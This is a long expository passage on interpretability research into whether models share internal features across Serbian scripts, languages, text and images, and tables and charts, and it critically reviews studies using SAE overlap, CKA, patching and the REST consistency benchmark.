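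Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, took 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and prepared all of them in English and in both Serbian scripts. He ran them through five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At several layers of each model, he recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. For two sentences with sets of active features A and B, the overlap is the Jaccard similarity:

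J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score is the number of features active in both sentences divided by the number active in at least one. If each sentence activates 100 features and they share 73, the score is 73/127, or about 0.57.

Averaged over all models and layers, the same sentence in the two scripts scored 0.58. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts scored 0.28, and unrelated sentences in Serbian and English scored 0.19. The 0.28 baseline is surprisingly high, since two unrelated sentences with 100 features each would share about 44 of them. Some of these shared features may respond to Serbian in general, which would explain why the baseline is lower when one sentence is in English.

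The averages hide large differences between models:

| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence, other script | Paraphrase, same script | Paraphrase, other script | Unrelated sentence, other script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

(The last three columns average the two scripts or the two directions of comparison.)

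In the three largest models, a change of script alters the features less than a paraphrase does, as Karne concludes, but in the smallest model the paraphrase alters them less. The smallest model is also barely invariant, because its score for the same sentence is only 0.08 higher than for an unrelated one. In the largest model, this gap is 0.44. More than half of the increase comes from lower scores for unrelated sentences, so larger models are mainly better at telling different sentences apart.

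Memorised pairs of sentences are an unlikely explanation for Karne's result. Both scripts are in everyday use, so a model may have seen the same passage in each and learned to link the two copies. But a sentence in one script is unlikely to have appeared in the training data alongside its paraphrase in the other, and such pairs still scored about 0.47. The paraphrase test does not rule out the simpler explanation that the model has learned the two spellings of each common word. A paraphrase usually keeps some of the original's words, and those would produce some overlap even if the model had no representation of the sentence as a whole.

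The measure is also more lenient than the definition of invariance. A feature counts as shared if its activity exceeds 0.1 in both sentences, even if it is twenty times stronger in one. So the experiment establishes that the same features are active in both sentences (co-activation), but not that they respond with the same strength. Karne also did not intervene on the features to test whether Gemma uses them.

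### Overlap between languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the same overlap measure to paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. Its features come from a network trained to imitate Claude's MLPs rather than from an SAE, but they can be read in much the same way. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, translations of a paragraph shared the most features in the middle layers, as the semantic hub hypothesis predicts, while the first and last layers were highly specific to each language. Haiku's features generalised across languages better than a smaller model's, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

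Anthropic later noticed that the overlap increases with the length of the text. This might have been an artefact, because longer texts give irrelevant features more chances to fire. To check, the researchers compared only the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, and then only the last. The overlap between translations was higher for last sentences than for first sentences, while the overlap between unrelated sentences was lower. An artefact should not depend on the sentence's position, so Claude more likely builds up a fuller representation as it reads. If this preliminary result holds, an analyst's one-line remark is a harder case for invariance than a page of commentary.

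Grammar allows a more exact test than whole paragraphs, because linguists have already labelled which words are plural or past tense in many languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used such labels for 23 languages to study Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90 percent English, and Aya-23-8B, a model built to be multilingual. For each language and concept, they trained a probe on hidden states from the middle layer. Then they estimated which SAE features most influenced the probe's output and kept the top 32.

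For the same concept, different languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Different concepts shared only 13.9 percent of their multilingual features on average, so a few features that respond to everything don't explain all of the overlap. Llama's overlap was about as large as Aya's, which suggests that a model can develop shared grammatical features without balanced training data.

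Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features and tested the probes again. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61 percent. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features lowered it to 64 percent, so a small group of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop. But these tests don't show whether Llama uses the same features when it writes.

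Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they held a single feature at an artificial value. This was often enough to change a translation from present to past tense or from singular to plural, and it seldom disturbed other grammatical properties. But for some concepts, one feature was often not enough. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their normal range, and some outputs were nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had no similar effect on the translations.

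*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found a much wider gap between the number of features that recur and the number that consistently affect translation. It searched Gemma 2 for translation features in four settings that varied the prompt language, source language and translation direction. Twenty-two features appeared in all four, which would normally be good evidence that they do not depend on any one language. Only one behaved as a feature that triggers translation should, with a consistently positive effect when amplified and a consistently negative one when removed. The effects of the other 21 were small or changed sign between settings.

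Searching directly for causal effects has given more encouraging results. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the researchers trained an intervention to change how a model handles a grammatical rule in one language, such as subject-verb agreement in English, and then applied it to other languages. The intervention also worked in those languages, significantly better than interventions trained on random labels or on a different rule. Because the researchers optimised it for its effect on the output, they could find a shared mechanism without first finding a feature that looks shared.

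### The antonym circuit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced how such shared features worked together to produce the answer. The computation had three separable parts: the operation (find an antonym), the operand (small) and the language of the answer. Features for the operation and the operand were largely the same in all three prompts, while separate features represented the language.

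The researchers tested each part by replacing it:

- **Operation:** They suppressed the antonym features and inserted features from an English prompt asking for a synonym. Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- **Operand:** They replaced early features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
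- **Language:** They replaced the features that track the language. Claude gave the same answer in the new language.

This is much stronger evidence than overlap, because features taken from English had the same effect in French and Chinese. The language features, by contrast, are equivariant, meaning they change predictably with the language of the text.

The sharing was only partial. Of 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for all three. The features that lead Claude to say "large" also often promoted the English word more strongly than its French or Chinese equivalents, so the same internal answer may be easier to output in one language than in another.

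To switch the operation, the researchers had to insert the synonym features at well above their usual activity. They used six times the usual level, and the switch took effect at about four times in all three languages. The antonym task was also chosen from among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

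The researchers found the same kind of reuse in texts that are not translations of each other. One feature responds when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is active on "36+59", and also in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. This example is closer than antonyms are to a company's problem of recognising the same content in a chart, a spreadsheet and an analyst's remarks, because Claude had to recognise that the citation required a sum without seeing one written out.

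### Similar geometry without the same function

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five small models solve school mathematics problems and write out their reasoning in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 of the 250.

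To compare hidden states across languages, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). It asks whether two sets of states are arranged in the same way, without requiring them to point in the same direction. For each language, take the hidden state for every problem and subtract the average. Then make a table K of the similarities between problems, where the entry Kᵢⱼ is the product of the states for problems i and j, multiplied number by number and added up. With K for English and L for Chinese,

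CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is high if problems that are close together in English are also close together in Chinese.

CKA can reach its maximum of 1 even when no feature is shared. Suppose two problems have the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in English, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in Chinese. In both languages, the similarity between each problem and itself is 1, and the similarity between the two problems is −1, so CKA is 1. But a feature equal to the first number in the state separates the problems in English and is 0 for both in Chinese.

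Bogdanov and Huang therefore also used patching to test whether features could be exchanged. They took hidden states from two solutions to the same problem, such as one in German and one in French, and identified the SAE features active in both. They replaced the German values of these features with the French ones, left the rest of the state alone, and let the model continue. Then they measured how much the next-token probabilities changed and divided the change by the number of features replaced. If the features are interchangeable, the change should be small.

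They did this with two SAEs at each layer. One was an ordinary SAE. The other had an extra training objective that rewarded similar feature activity for the same problem in any language. If similar geometry meant similar function, the second SAE should have had higher CKA and less disruptive swaps. It nearly always had higher CKA, but the swaps became less disruptive in only 39 of 78 layers:

| Model | Active features shared, ordinary SAE | Typical gain in CKA | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
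|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Llama had by far the largest gain in CKA, yet its swaps improved in fewer than half of its layers. In Gemma, languages shared around 90 percent of their active features even with the ordinary SAE, but exchanging the values of those features changed the most likely next token in 18 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the layer. Some disruption is expected when a swap replaces more than a hundred features at once. But Gemma's overlap was also high partly because much of it had little to do with the problem being solved. In the one Gemma layer where the researchers tested this, swapping in features from a different problem was slightly less disruptive than swapping in features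 from the same problem.

In most of the other checks, features from the same problem did fit better, so the shared features usually carry some information about the problem. But when Bogdanov and Huang examined the most consistently shared features, they found little mathematical content. The features responded to the full stop after an answer, to "is", "ist" or "es" just before it, or to the start of a reasoning step. An analyst who found such features shared between French and English financial reports could easily mistake a similar writing style for evidence that the model understands the figures the same way in both languages.

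The swaps may also make the features look less interchangeable than they are. Each model wrote its own solution in each language, and the researchers matched positions by counting tokens back from the end. Forty tokens from the end, the German solution might still be in the middle of a multiplication while the French one is already at the result. Swapping between those positions would be disruptive even if both languages used the same features. For Llama and Phi, rescaling the hidden states also reversed the result in three of the four layers rechecked, while the results for the two Qwen layers did not change.

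### What kind of sharing each test establishes

| Kind of sharing | Where the evidence comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation: the same feature fires on both inputs | Sensitivity scores, the Serbian sentences, translated paragraphs, the top features for grammar | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Similar geometry: both sets of inputs are arranged alike | CKA on the mathematics problems | Whether any single feature carries over |
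| Same causal role: changing the feature has the matching effect on both | The antonym swaps, steering in translation, interventions on agreement | How common this is beyond the tasks chosen |

Removing features from the grammar probes falls between the first and last rows because it shows a causal effect on the probe but not on the model's output.

Only the last kind of sharing would justify expecting the model to give the same answer whether it reads an English remark or a French one. To test for it with a French analyst at the invented company who reports that "les ventes ont fortement chuté" (sales fell sharply), a researcher could take the feature for falling revenue from the English remark, insert it into a French sentence about stable sales, and ask in French what had happened to revenue. If the feature has the same role in both languages, the model should report a fall, and its answers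 to other questions about the sentence should stay the same.

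## The same question as text and as an image

A manager who wants a model to check revenue figures for three quarters can paste them into the chat or upload a screenshot of them. The words and numbers are identical, but only the screenshot passes through an image encoder, so the two versions start out with very different hidden states. Deeper in the model, the hidden states at image positions come to resemble those for text, but the model may still answer the two versions differently.

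### The modality gap

CLIP and similar models summarise a whole picture or sentence as a single list of numbers, called an embedding. Pictures occupy one region of the embedding space and captions another, even though training pulls each picture's embedding towards that of its caption. This separation is called the modality gap. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) credits Liang and colleagues with first showing it in CLIP. Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the start of training, when each encoder places all its inputs in a narrow cone. The training objective then preserves the two cones.

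A model can have invariant features despite a gap. A fixed difference between pictures and captions need not affect a feature, just as the number for format did not affect the revenue feature in the three-number example. It is a bigger problem if the same concept points in different directions in pictures and in text.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, looked for such differences. They write the embeddings of a picture, x, and its caption, y, as sums over n concepts:

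x = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + … + zₙφₙ

y = z₁ψ₁ + z₂ψ₂ + … + zₙψₙ

Here zᵢ is the strength of concept i, φᵢ is its direction in pictures and ψᵢ is its direction in text. The proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. If φᵢ and ψᵢ were also the same for every concept, x and y would be identical and their cosine similarity would be 1. Real pairs have a lower similarity on average, so under this assumption at least one concept must have different directions in pictures and text. But captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so missing content could produce some of the gap even if all the directions matched.

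Lee and colleagues computed embeddings of paired pictures and captions with four models, including CLIP, and trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the pictures and another on the captions. To find features for the same concept, they looked for a picture feature and a caption feature whose activity rose and fell together across the pairs. In CLIP, two features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions were about 55 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.58). Even when the correlation was 0.8 or higher, the two directions typically differed.

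Some of that angle may come from the SAEs, because two SAEs trained separately can learn different directions even from identical data. Training two SAEs on the same pictures would show how large this effect is. Features that rise and fall together may also represent related things rather than the same thing, such as a bat in the picture and the word "baseball" in the caption.

### How training choices can make a feature look shared

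The same embeddings can yield either one shared feature or two separate ones. If baseball has one direction in pictures and another in text, an SAE with enough features reconstructs both more accurately by using a separate feature for each. One would then fire on pictures of baseball and the other on text about it, and neither would be invariant.

Some researchers discourage this by adding a reward to the training objective when a feature is active on both halves of a pair. Lee and colleagues worked out the effect of one such reward in the simplest case, a single concept whose two directions have cosine similarity ρ. The SAE switches from two features to one when the weight on the reward passes

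λ* = 2(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

For baseball, with ρ = 0.58, the threshold is about 0.53. Above it, the SAE learns one feature that points halfway between the two directions. The reconstruction then loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared strength, or about 21 percent, in each modality. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would therefore produce an "invariant" baseball feature without any change to the embedding model. An SAE with too few features can also merge nearby directions, even if they represent different concepts.

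Training separate SAEs on pictures and captions can also hide a correspondence that exists. Lee and colleagues tried to match pictures to captions by comparing which features were active. With separate SAEs this almost never worked, because a feature's number in one SAE is unrelated to the same number in the other. After they paired the features by correlation and renumbered them, the right caption ranked first for 16.0 percent of pictures, compared with 6.1 percent for a single SAE trained on both. Renumbering didn't change the features' directions, so the correspondence was already present in CLIP's embeddings.

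Lee and colleagues also tested the pairing with an intervention. For each of 80 kinds of object, they found the caption feature most associated with it and looked up that feature's partner for pictures. When they added the partner's direction to embeddings of pictures without the object, the nearest matches were more likely to contain the object than when they used SAEs trained with a reward. This is evidence that the paired features have related functions, at least in image search.

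In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open vision-language model which, unlike CLIP, writes answers. An ordinary SAE treats each image patch separately, and its feature for a park bench may also fire on the grass. Liao and colleagues grouped patches into regions based on their positions and the model's attention between them. They added penalties that encourage a feature to cover a whole region and discourage different regions from sharing features.

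At layer 15, the average overlap between the patches that activate a feature and a coherent region of the image rose from 0.516 to 0.594 (1 is a perfect match). At layer 5, the share of features whose image and text descriptions agreed rose by 4.3 percent. Other language models wrote the descriptions and judged whether they agreed. The penalties applied only to image patches and the vision-language model did not change, so the increase came from the SAE.

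An invariant feature is therefore stronger evidence about a model if nothing in the SAE's training favoured a match. The Golden Gate Bridge feature meets this condition because its SAE was trained only on text. Comparing a model's answers to the same question as text and as an image avoids the problem, because it doesn't require an SAE.

### One question in three forms

van Sprang and colleagues built a benchmark called REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), which gives a model each question as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture. For a multiple-choice question, the mixture shows the question as a picture and the options as text.

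The questions come from four sets. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, ARC has school science questions, and GSM-Symbolic has arithmetic word problems. The fourth, SOEBENCH, is a new set of 150 puzzles in which the model has to work out the value of an expression like 3B − A + 2C from equations such as 2A + B = 15. The researchers generated these puzzles themselves, so the models could not have seen them in training.

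The pictures are meant to be easy to read, with black letters on white, at most 800 characters and no complicated mathematical notation. The model also transcribes each picture in response to a separate prompt, and the main scores include only the questions where it got every letter and digit right.

The Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) is the share of all N questions to which the model gives the same answer in all three forms:

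RER = |{q : text answer = image answer = mixed answer}| / N

The Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) counts only the questions that the model answers correctly in at least one form. It is the share of these that the model gets wrong in another form:

CFR = |{q : 1 ≤ C(q) < 3}| / N_c

Here C(q) is the number of forms in which the model answers question q correctly, and N_c is the number of questions with at least one correct answer. Suppose a model gets six out of ten questions right in every form and two right in only some forms. On the ninth question it gives the same wrong answer in all three forms, and on the tenth it gives different wrong answers. Its RER is 7/10, because a repeated mistake counts as agreement. Its CFR is 2/8.

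| Model | RER | CFR | MMLU accuracy, text | MMLU accuracy, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 | 89.3 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 90.1 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 19.6 | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 26.0 | 84.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 | 81.6 | 78.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 47.0 | 31.4 |
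| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 | 29.5 | 25.3 |

(All figures are percentages. RER and CFR are averages over the four sets of questions.)

These are eight of the 15 models tested, including the best and the worst. Misread text explains little of the disagreement, because excluding the questions a model transcribed wrongly raised its RER by at most 1.6 points. But the models transcribed the text in response to a separate prompt, so a model could have copied a digit correctly there and still have misread it while solving the problem.

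Similar overall accuracy on text and images can hide inconsistent answers. InternVL3-14B got almost the same MMLU score from both, yet it failed in at least one form on 17.8 percent of the MMLU questions it could answer. Its errors fell on different questions in each form and cancelled out in the averages.

Most models did better with text on the three older sets, and van Sprang and colleagues conclude that text is inherently easier for the models. The evidence is weaker on SOEBENCH, their new set of puzzles, where six of the 15 models scored higher with images. InternVL3-2B, for example, solved 33.3 percent from images and 14.0 percent from text. Some of the advantage of text on the older sets may therefore come from questions that the models had seen as text in training.

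### What else lowers agreement

The lowest scores mostly reflect a lack of ability. A model that guesses will often give inconsistent answers, whatever the format. Phi-3.5 solved about 1 percent of the SOEBENCH puzzles from text and never gave the same answer in all three forms. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's average includes a zero for SOEBENCH, where it copied an example from the prompt instead of transcribing the picture. On MMLU its answers matched 2.3 percent of the time, below the roughly 6 percent expected from random guesses among four options. Missing or badly formatted answers could explain the difference.

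The scores at the top of the table are hard to interpret because van Sprang and colleagues do not report a re-send rate, the share of answers that change when the identical input is sent again. They set the randomness of the output to zero where they could, but GPT-5-mini does not offer that setting. If a model gave its usual answer to each question 97 percent of the time, three sends of the identical text would all agree about 91 percent of the time (0.97³ ≈ 0.91), which is almost exactly GPT-5-mini's score. Its disagreements may still be due to format, but REST can't separate that from random variation. Random variation is a much less likely explanation for a consistent loss such as GPT-4o-mini's drop from 84.4 to 77.0 percent on MMLU.

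Output limits may also affect the scores. The models had to fit their reasoning and answer into 1,024 tokens, or 2,048 for SOEBENCH because 1,024 was not always enough. Any answer in the wrong format counted as incorrect, so a solution cut off by the limit normally would too. If a model writes longer solutions when it works from an image, some apparent reasoning failures would be unfinished answers. Van Sprang and colleagues do not say how often the models reached the limit.

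Using larger versions of the same models raised agreement only a little, if at all. InternVL3 improved from 78.4 to 80.8 percent when its size rose from 14 to 78 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL scored slightly lower with 72 billion parameters than with 32 billion. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with its thinking mode off. The results are therefore a poor guide to larger models released since then, especially ones that reason at length before they answer.

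### Transcription, resolution and colour

If a model reads a picture correctly but reasons less well about it, asking for a transcription first might help, because the model would then have the question in its context as ordinary text. van Sprang and colleagues tried this, with mixed results:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM-Symbolic | SOEBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +1.2 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
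| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −3.5 | −2.5 | +0.4 | +10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −0.3 | +0.2 | +9.1 | −5.3 |
| Phi-4 | +2.2 | +9.0 | +6.2 | −4.0 |

(Change in accuracy on images, in percentage points, when the model transcribes first.)

InternVL3-2B had the largest loss, falling from 33.3 to 9.3 percent on SOEBENCH. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite improved from about 50 to 60 percent on GSM-Symbolic, but this was still well below the 79 percent it scored when it received the questions as text. If a model writes the transcription and the solution in one response, the transcription also uses up part of the output limit, which may explain some of the losses. The manager with the screenshot should therefore test this approach before relying on it. If she has the original figures, she can avoid the problem by pasting them as text.

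A harder version of the benchmark, REST+, gives each of 1,085 MMLU questions as text and as ten different images. Nine of these combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth uses coloured letters. The best model, InternVL3-14B, gave the same answer throughout for 72.1 percent of questions, and GPT-5-mini did so for 67.6 percent. These scores are much lower than those on REST, where only three answers have to match instead of up to eleven. GPT-5-mini's agreement on MMLU was 85.8 percent in REST. If each answer varied independently at the rate this implies, all eleven would match only about 57 percent of the time. So its lower score on REST+ doesn't show that fonts, resolution or colour further reduced its consistency.

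Low resolution affects some models mainly by making text harder to read. When resolution dropped from 200 to 50 dots per inch, the share of pictures that Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed perfectly fell from 94.3 to 57.4 percent, and its agreement with itself fell from 76.3 to 53.6 percent. Among the pictures it transcribed correctly, agreement was slightly higher at 50 (78.5 percent) than at 200 (76.8 percent). GPT-5-mini's agreement on correctly transcribed pictures was instead lower at 50 (75.1 percent) than at 200 (84.0 percent). Of the 15 models, nine agreed with themselves more at 200 than at 50 on correctly transcribed pictures, and six agreed less. Models correctly transcribed different sets of questions at each resolution, so part of these differences may reflect how hard the questions were.

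The effect of colour is less certain. van Sprang and colleagues report that most models did better with coloured letters than with black ones, often with red or yellow. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 86.8 percent on red text and 81.9 percent on black. But every question appeared in black, while each colour appeared on only about a sixth of the questions, or roughly 180, which gives a score near 85 percent a standard error of almost 3 points. The red questions were also the same for every model, so an easier set would have raised many models' scores together. A fair comparison would use the black versions of the same questions. Every model did better with at least one colour, but this is also weak evidence, because one of six colours could beat black by chance.

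All of these pictures contained only text. In a small additional test, van Sprang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions, such as whether a bishop could capture a pawn. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4 percent correctly from a written description, 94.0 percent from a computer-drawn board and 61.5 percent from a photograph of a real board. Guessing would get about half right. With a photograph, the model has to identify objects and their positions, which resembles reading a chart more than reading a line of text does.

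### Directions that carry an answer

REST compares answers but does not show where in the model they diverge. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, looked for that point in three omni models (Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5), which accept audio as well as images and text. Each model received 1,815 multiple-choice questions from two families of tasks, once with a sound and once with a matching image. The answer options were the same both times. Depending on the model and task, the two answers differed on 23 to 70 percent of questions.

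Cho and Park trained a probe to predict the model's choice of A, B, C or D from its hidden state at the end of the prompt, where it makes that choice. The probe scores each letter, but only the differences between the four scores matter, so three directions are enough to describe them. Cho and Park call the space spanned by these directions the answer subspace. In the final layer, they could read the model's choice from this subspace in 94 to nearly 100 percent of cases. When they shuffled the options among the letters, the decoded answer still matched the model's new choice at least about 95 percent of the time.

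They then removed these three directions from the hidden states and trained another probe to predict whether the audio and image answers would differ. Its accuracy was between 66 and 73 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Just two directions gave nearly the same accuracy. With only the answer subspace, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent.

It would be natural to suspect that the two directions cause the disagreement. To test this, Cho and Park pushed the hidden states along different directions about three-quarters of the way through each model. They measured each push in standard deviations, so a push of 2 is twice the typical variation along those directions. The table gives the lowest and highest share of answers that changed across the three models and two families of tasks:

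| Size of push | Answer directions | Disagreement directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2–11% | 0–1% | 0–0.5% |
| 10 | 17–81% | 0–2% | 0–1.5% |
| 40 | 83–100% | 0–5% | 0.5–9% |

The disagreement directions had no more effect than random ones. Like the successful probes in earlier experiments, they contain information that the model may not use.

The contrast with the answer directions is partly due to measuring pushes in standard deviations. For Qwen2.5-Omni on one family of tasks, hidden states vary about nine times as much along the answer directions as along the disagreement directions. A push of 40 standard deviations along the disagreement directions therefore covers about the same distance as a push of 5 along the answer directions. The push along the disagreement directions changed 1.5 percent of answers and the one along the answer directions changed 9 percent,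 a much smaller difference than the last row of the table suggests. The push along the disagreement directions also faded through the later layers. In a check on 40 questions, a push of 40 standard deviations had shrunk to less than one by the output, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the change persisted.

When Cho and Park deleted the answer directions from the hidden state, at the same depth where they had pushed along them, at most 9 of 240 answers changed. So a large push along these directions can change an answer, but the model doesn't depend on them at that depth to choose a letter. It may also encode the answer in other directions, or recompute it in later layers.

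Cho and Park also created disagreement artificially. They took questions that the model had answered the same way from audio and from an image, and pushed the answer directions for only one of the two. With a push of 40, the answers differed on 77 to 100 percent of questions, compared with 5 to 25 percent when they applied the same push to both. At pushes of 5 or less, pushing both produced more disagreement than pushing one. The large pushes show that a mismatch in the answer directions is enough to make the answers differ, but not what causes the mismatch when nobody intervenes.

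The disagreement directions would not help the manager spot an unreliable answer. The probe needs the hidden states from both versions of a question, and once the model has run on both, she could compare the two answers directly.

### Whether similarity explains consistency

van Sprang and colleagues propose that models answer inconsistently when their representations of text and images occupy different regions. To test this, they gave the open models in their study 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, along with the label of each photograph as text. For each photograph, they averaged the hidden states over all its positions and checked whether its own label was the closest of the 1,000. A model's score was the share of photographs matched correctly at its best layer. Models with higher scores also tended to have a higher RER.

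This score doesn't measure whether photographs and labels occupy the same region. If every photograph had a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own label and 0.25 with every other label, the score would be perfect even though all the photographs would be far from all the labels. The correlation therefore supports the narrower claim that consistent models preserve the distinctions between concepts across text and images. General ability could also produce the correlation. RER rises with scores on MMMU, a broad test of vision-language models, so stronger models may do better at both matching and answering.

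Cho and Park provide only an indirect test of the modality gap as an explanation, because they compared audio with images and had no text condition. A probe on the hidden state distinguished audio from image inputs with perfect accuracy, so their models did have a gap. But the direction separating the two was almost at right angles to the answer directions, with cosine similarities between 0.01 and 0.07, so moving every image state towards the audio states by the same amount would hardly shift it along the answer directions at that depth. A gap in earlier layers could still matter, because later layers might turn it into different answers.

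The information that predicted disagreement varied from question to question, and Cho and Park don't know what it represents. They suggest it may partly reflect difficulty or ambiguity. Hard questions might produce different answers even if the model received the same image twice, so testing this explanation also requires a re-send rate.

These results are evidence against a fixed gap being the direct cause of inconsistent answers, but specific differences between the text and image states could still be responsible. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest training a model to make its text and image representations more similar and checking whether its RER rises. If Cho and Park's result carries over from audio to text, aligning the answer directions should help more than closing the average gap, which should have little effect.

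## The same data as a table and as a chart

A screenshot of a table shows the figures as digits. A bar chart of the invented company's revenue may have digits only along its axis, so a model has to work out 120, 118 and 97 from the heights of the bars. A feature for falling revenue can respond alike to the chart and the spreadsheet only if the model gets those values right.

### Checking claims against both formats

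Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Format Matters*, measured how much worse models do when a chart replaces a table. They gave 12 open vision-language models a claim from a computer science paper and the results it was about, and asked whether the results supported or refuted the claim. The results came either as a table in text form or as a chart of the same numbers. The researchers drew four charts for each of 70 tables, which had 162 claims in total: a coloured bar chart, a bar chart with patterns instead of colours, a line chart, and a chart that swapped the roles of the methods and the metrics.

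They scored the answers by macro-F1. For the label "supported", let TP be the number of claims that a model correctly calls supported, FP the number it wrongly calls supported, and FN the number of supported claims it misses. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "supported" and the F1 for "refuted", usually multiplied by 100. It penalises a model that favours one label. If five of ten claims are supported and a model labels all ten "supported", its accuracy is 50 percent but its macro-F1 is 33.3, because its F1 is 0.67 for "supported" and 0 for "refuted". Random guessing would score about 50.

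| Model | 162 claims: table | 162 claims: chart | 162 claims: both | 152 claims: table | 152 claims: chart | 152 claims: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 94.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.4 | 55.7 | 70.2 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 57.6 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 59.8 | 48.1 | 49.7 |
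| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 56.7 | 33.4 | 37.1 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 42.8 |

(Macro-F1 for six of the 12 models. For the 162 claims, the chart column averages the four kinds of chart, and "both" adds the coloured bar chart to the table.)

On the 162 claims, 11 of the 12 models scored 9.3 to 23.3 points higher with tables than with charts. The exception, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, was not much better than guessing with either format. The kind of chart made little difference. The models averaged 53.0 on coloured bars and 50.4 on patterned bars, the hardest kind.

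The second set has 152 claims about 76 bar and line charts. Again 11 models did better with tables, but the gap was often much smaller. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it shrank from 17.8 points to 2.0. Most of the first set's claims came from scientists writing about tables, and software drew the charts later. For the second set, annotators started with existing charts. They saw each chart beside its table, discarded unsuitable ones, and wrote one true and one false claim for each that remained. The second set's claims are therefore more likely to concern things that a chart shows clearly. In the invented company's chart, the fall from 118 to 97 million is easy to see, but the fall from 120 to 118 million might span only a few pixels.

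LLaVA-v1.6-34B scores 33.3 on the second set. Half of the claims are true, so a model that gave every claim the same label would get the same score. The correlation between LLaVA's table answers and chart answers is also undefined, which would happen if one set of answers never varied. For this model, the gap between tables and charts reflects a failure to do the chart task at all.

For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the stronger models, answers from tables and from coloured bar charts had a correlation of 0.34 on the 162 claims. If the model used both labels about equally often, its two answers matched on roughly two-thirds of the claims, about as often as answers from two unrelated models with the same scores would. On the second set, the correlation was 0.81, or a match on about 90 percent of claims, which is more than unrelated errors would produce.

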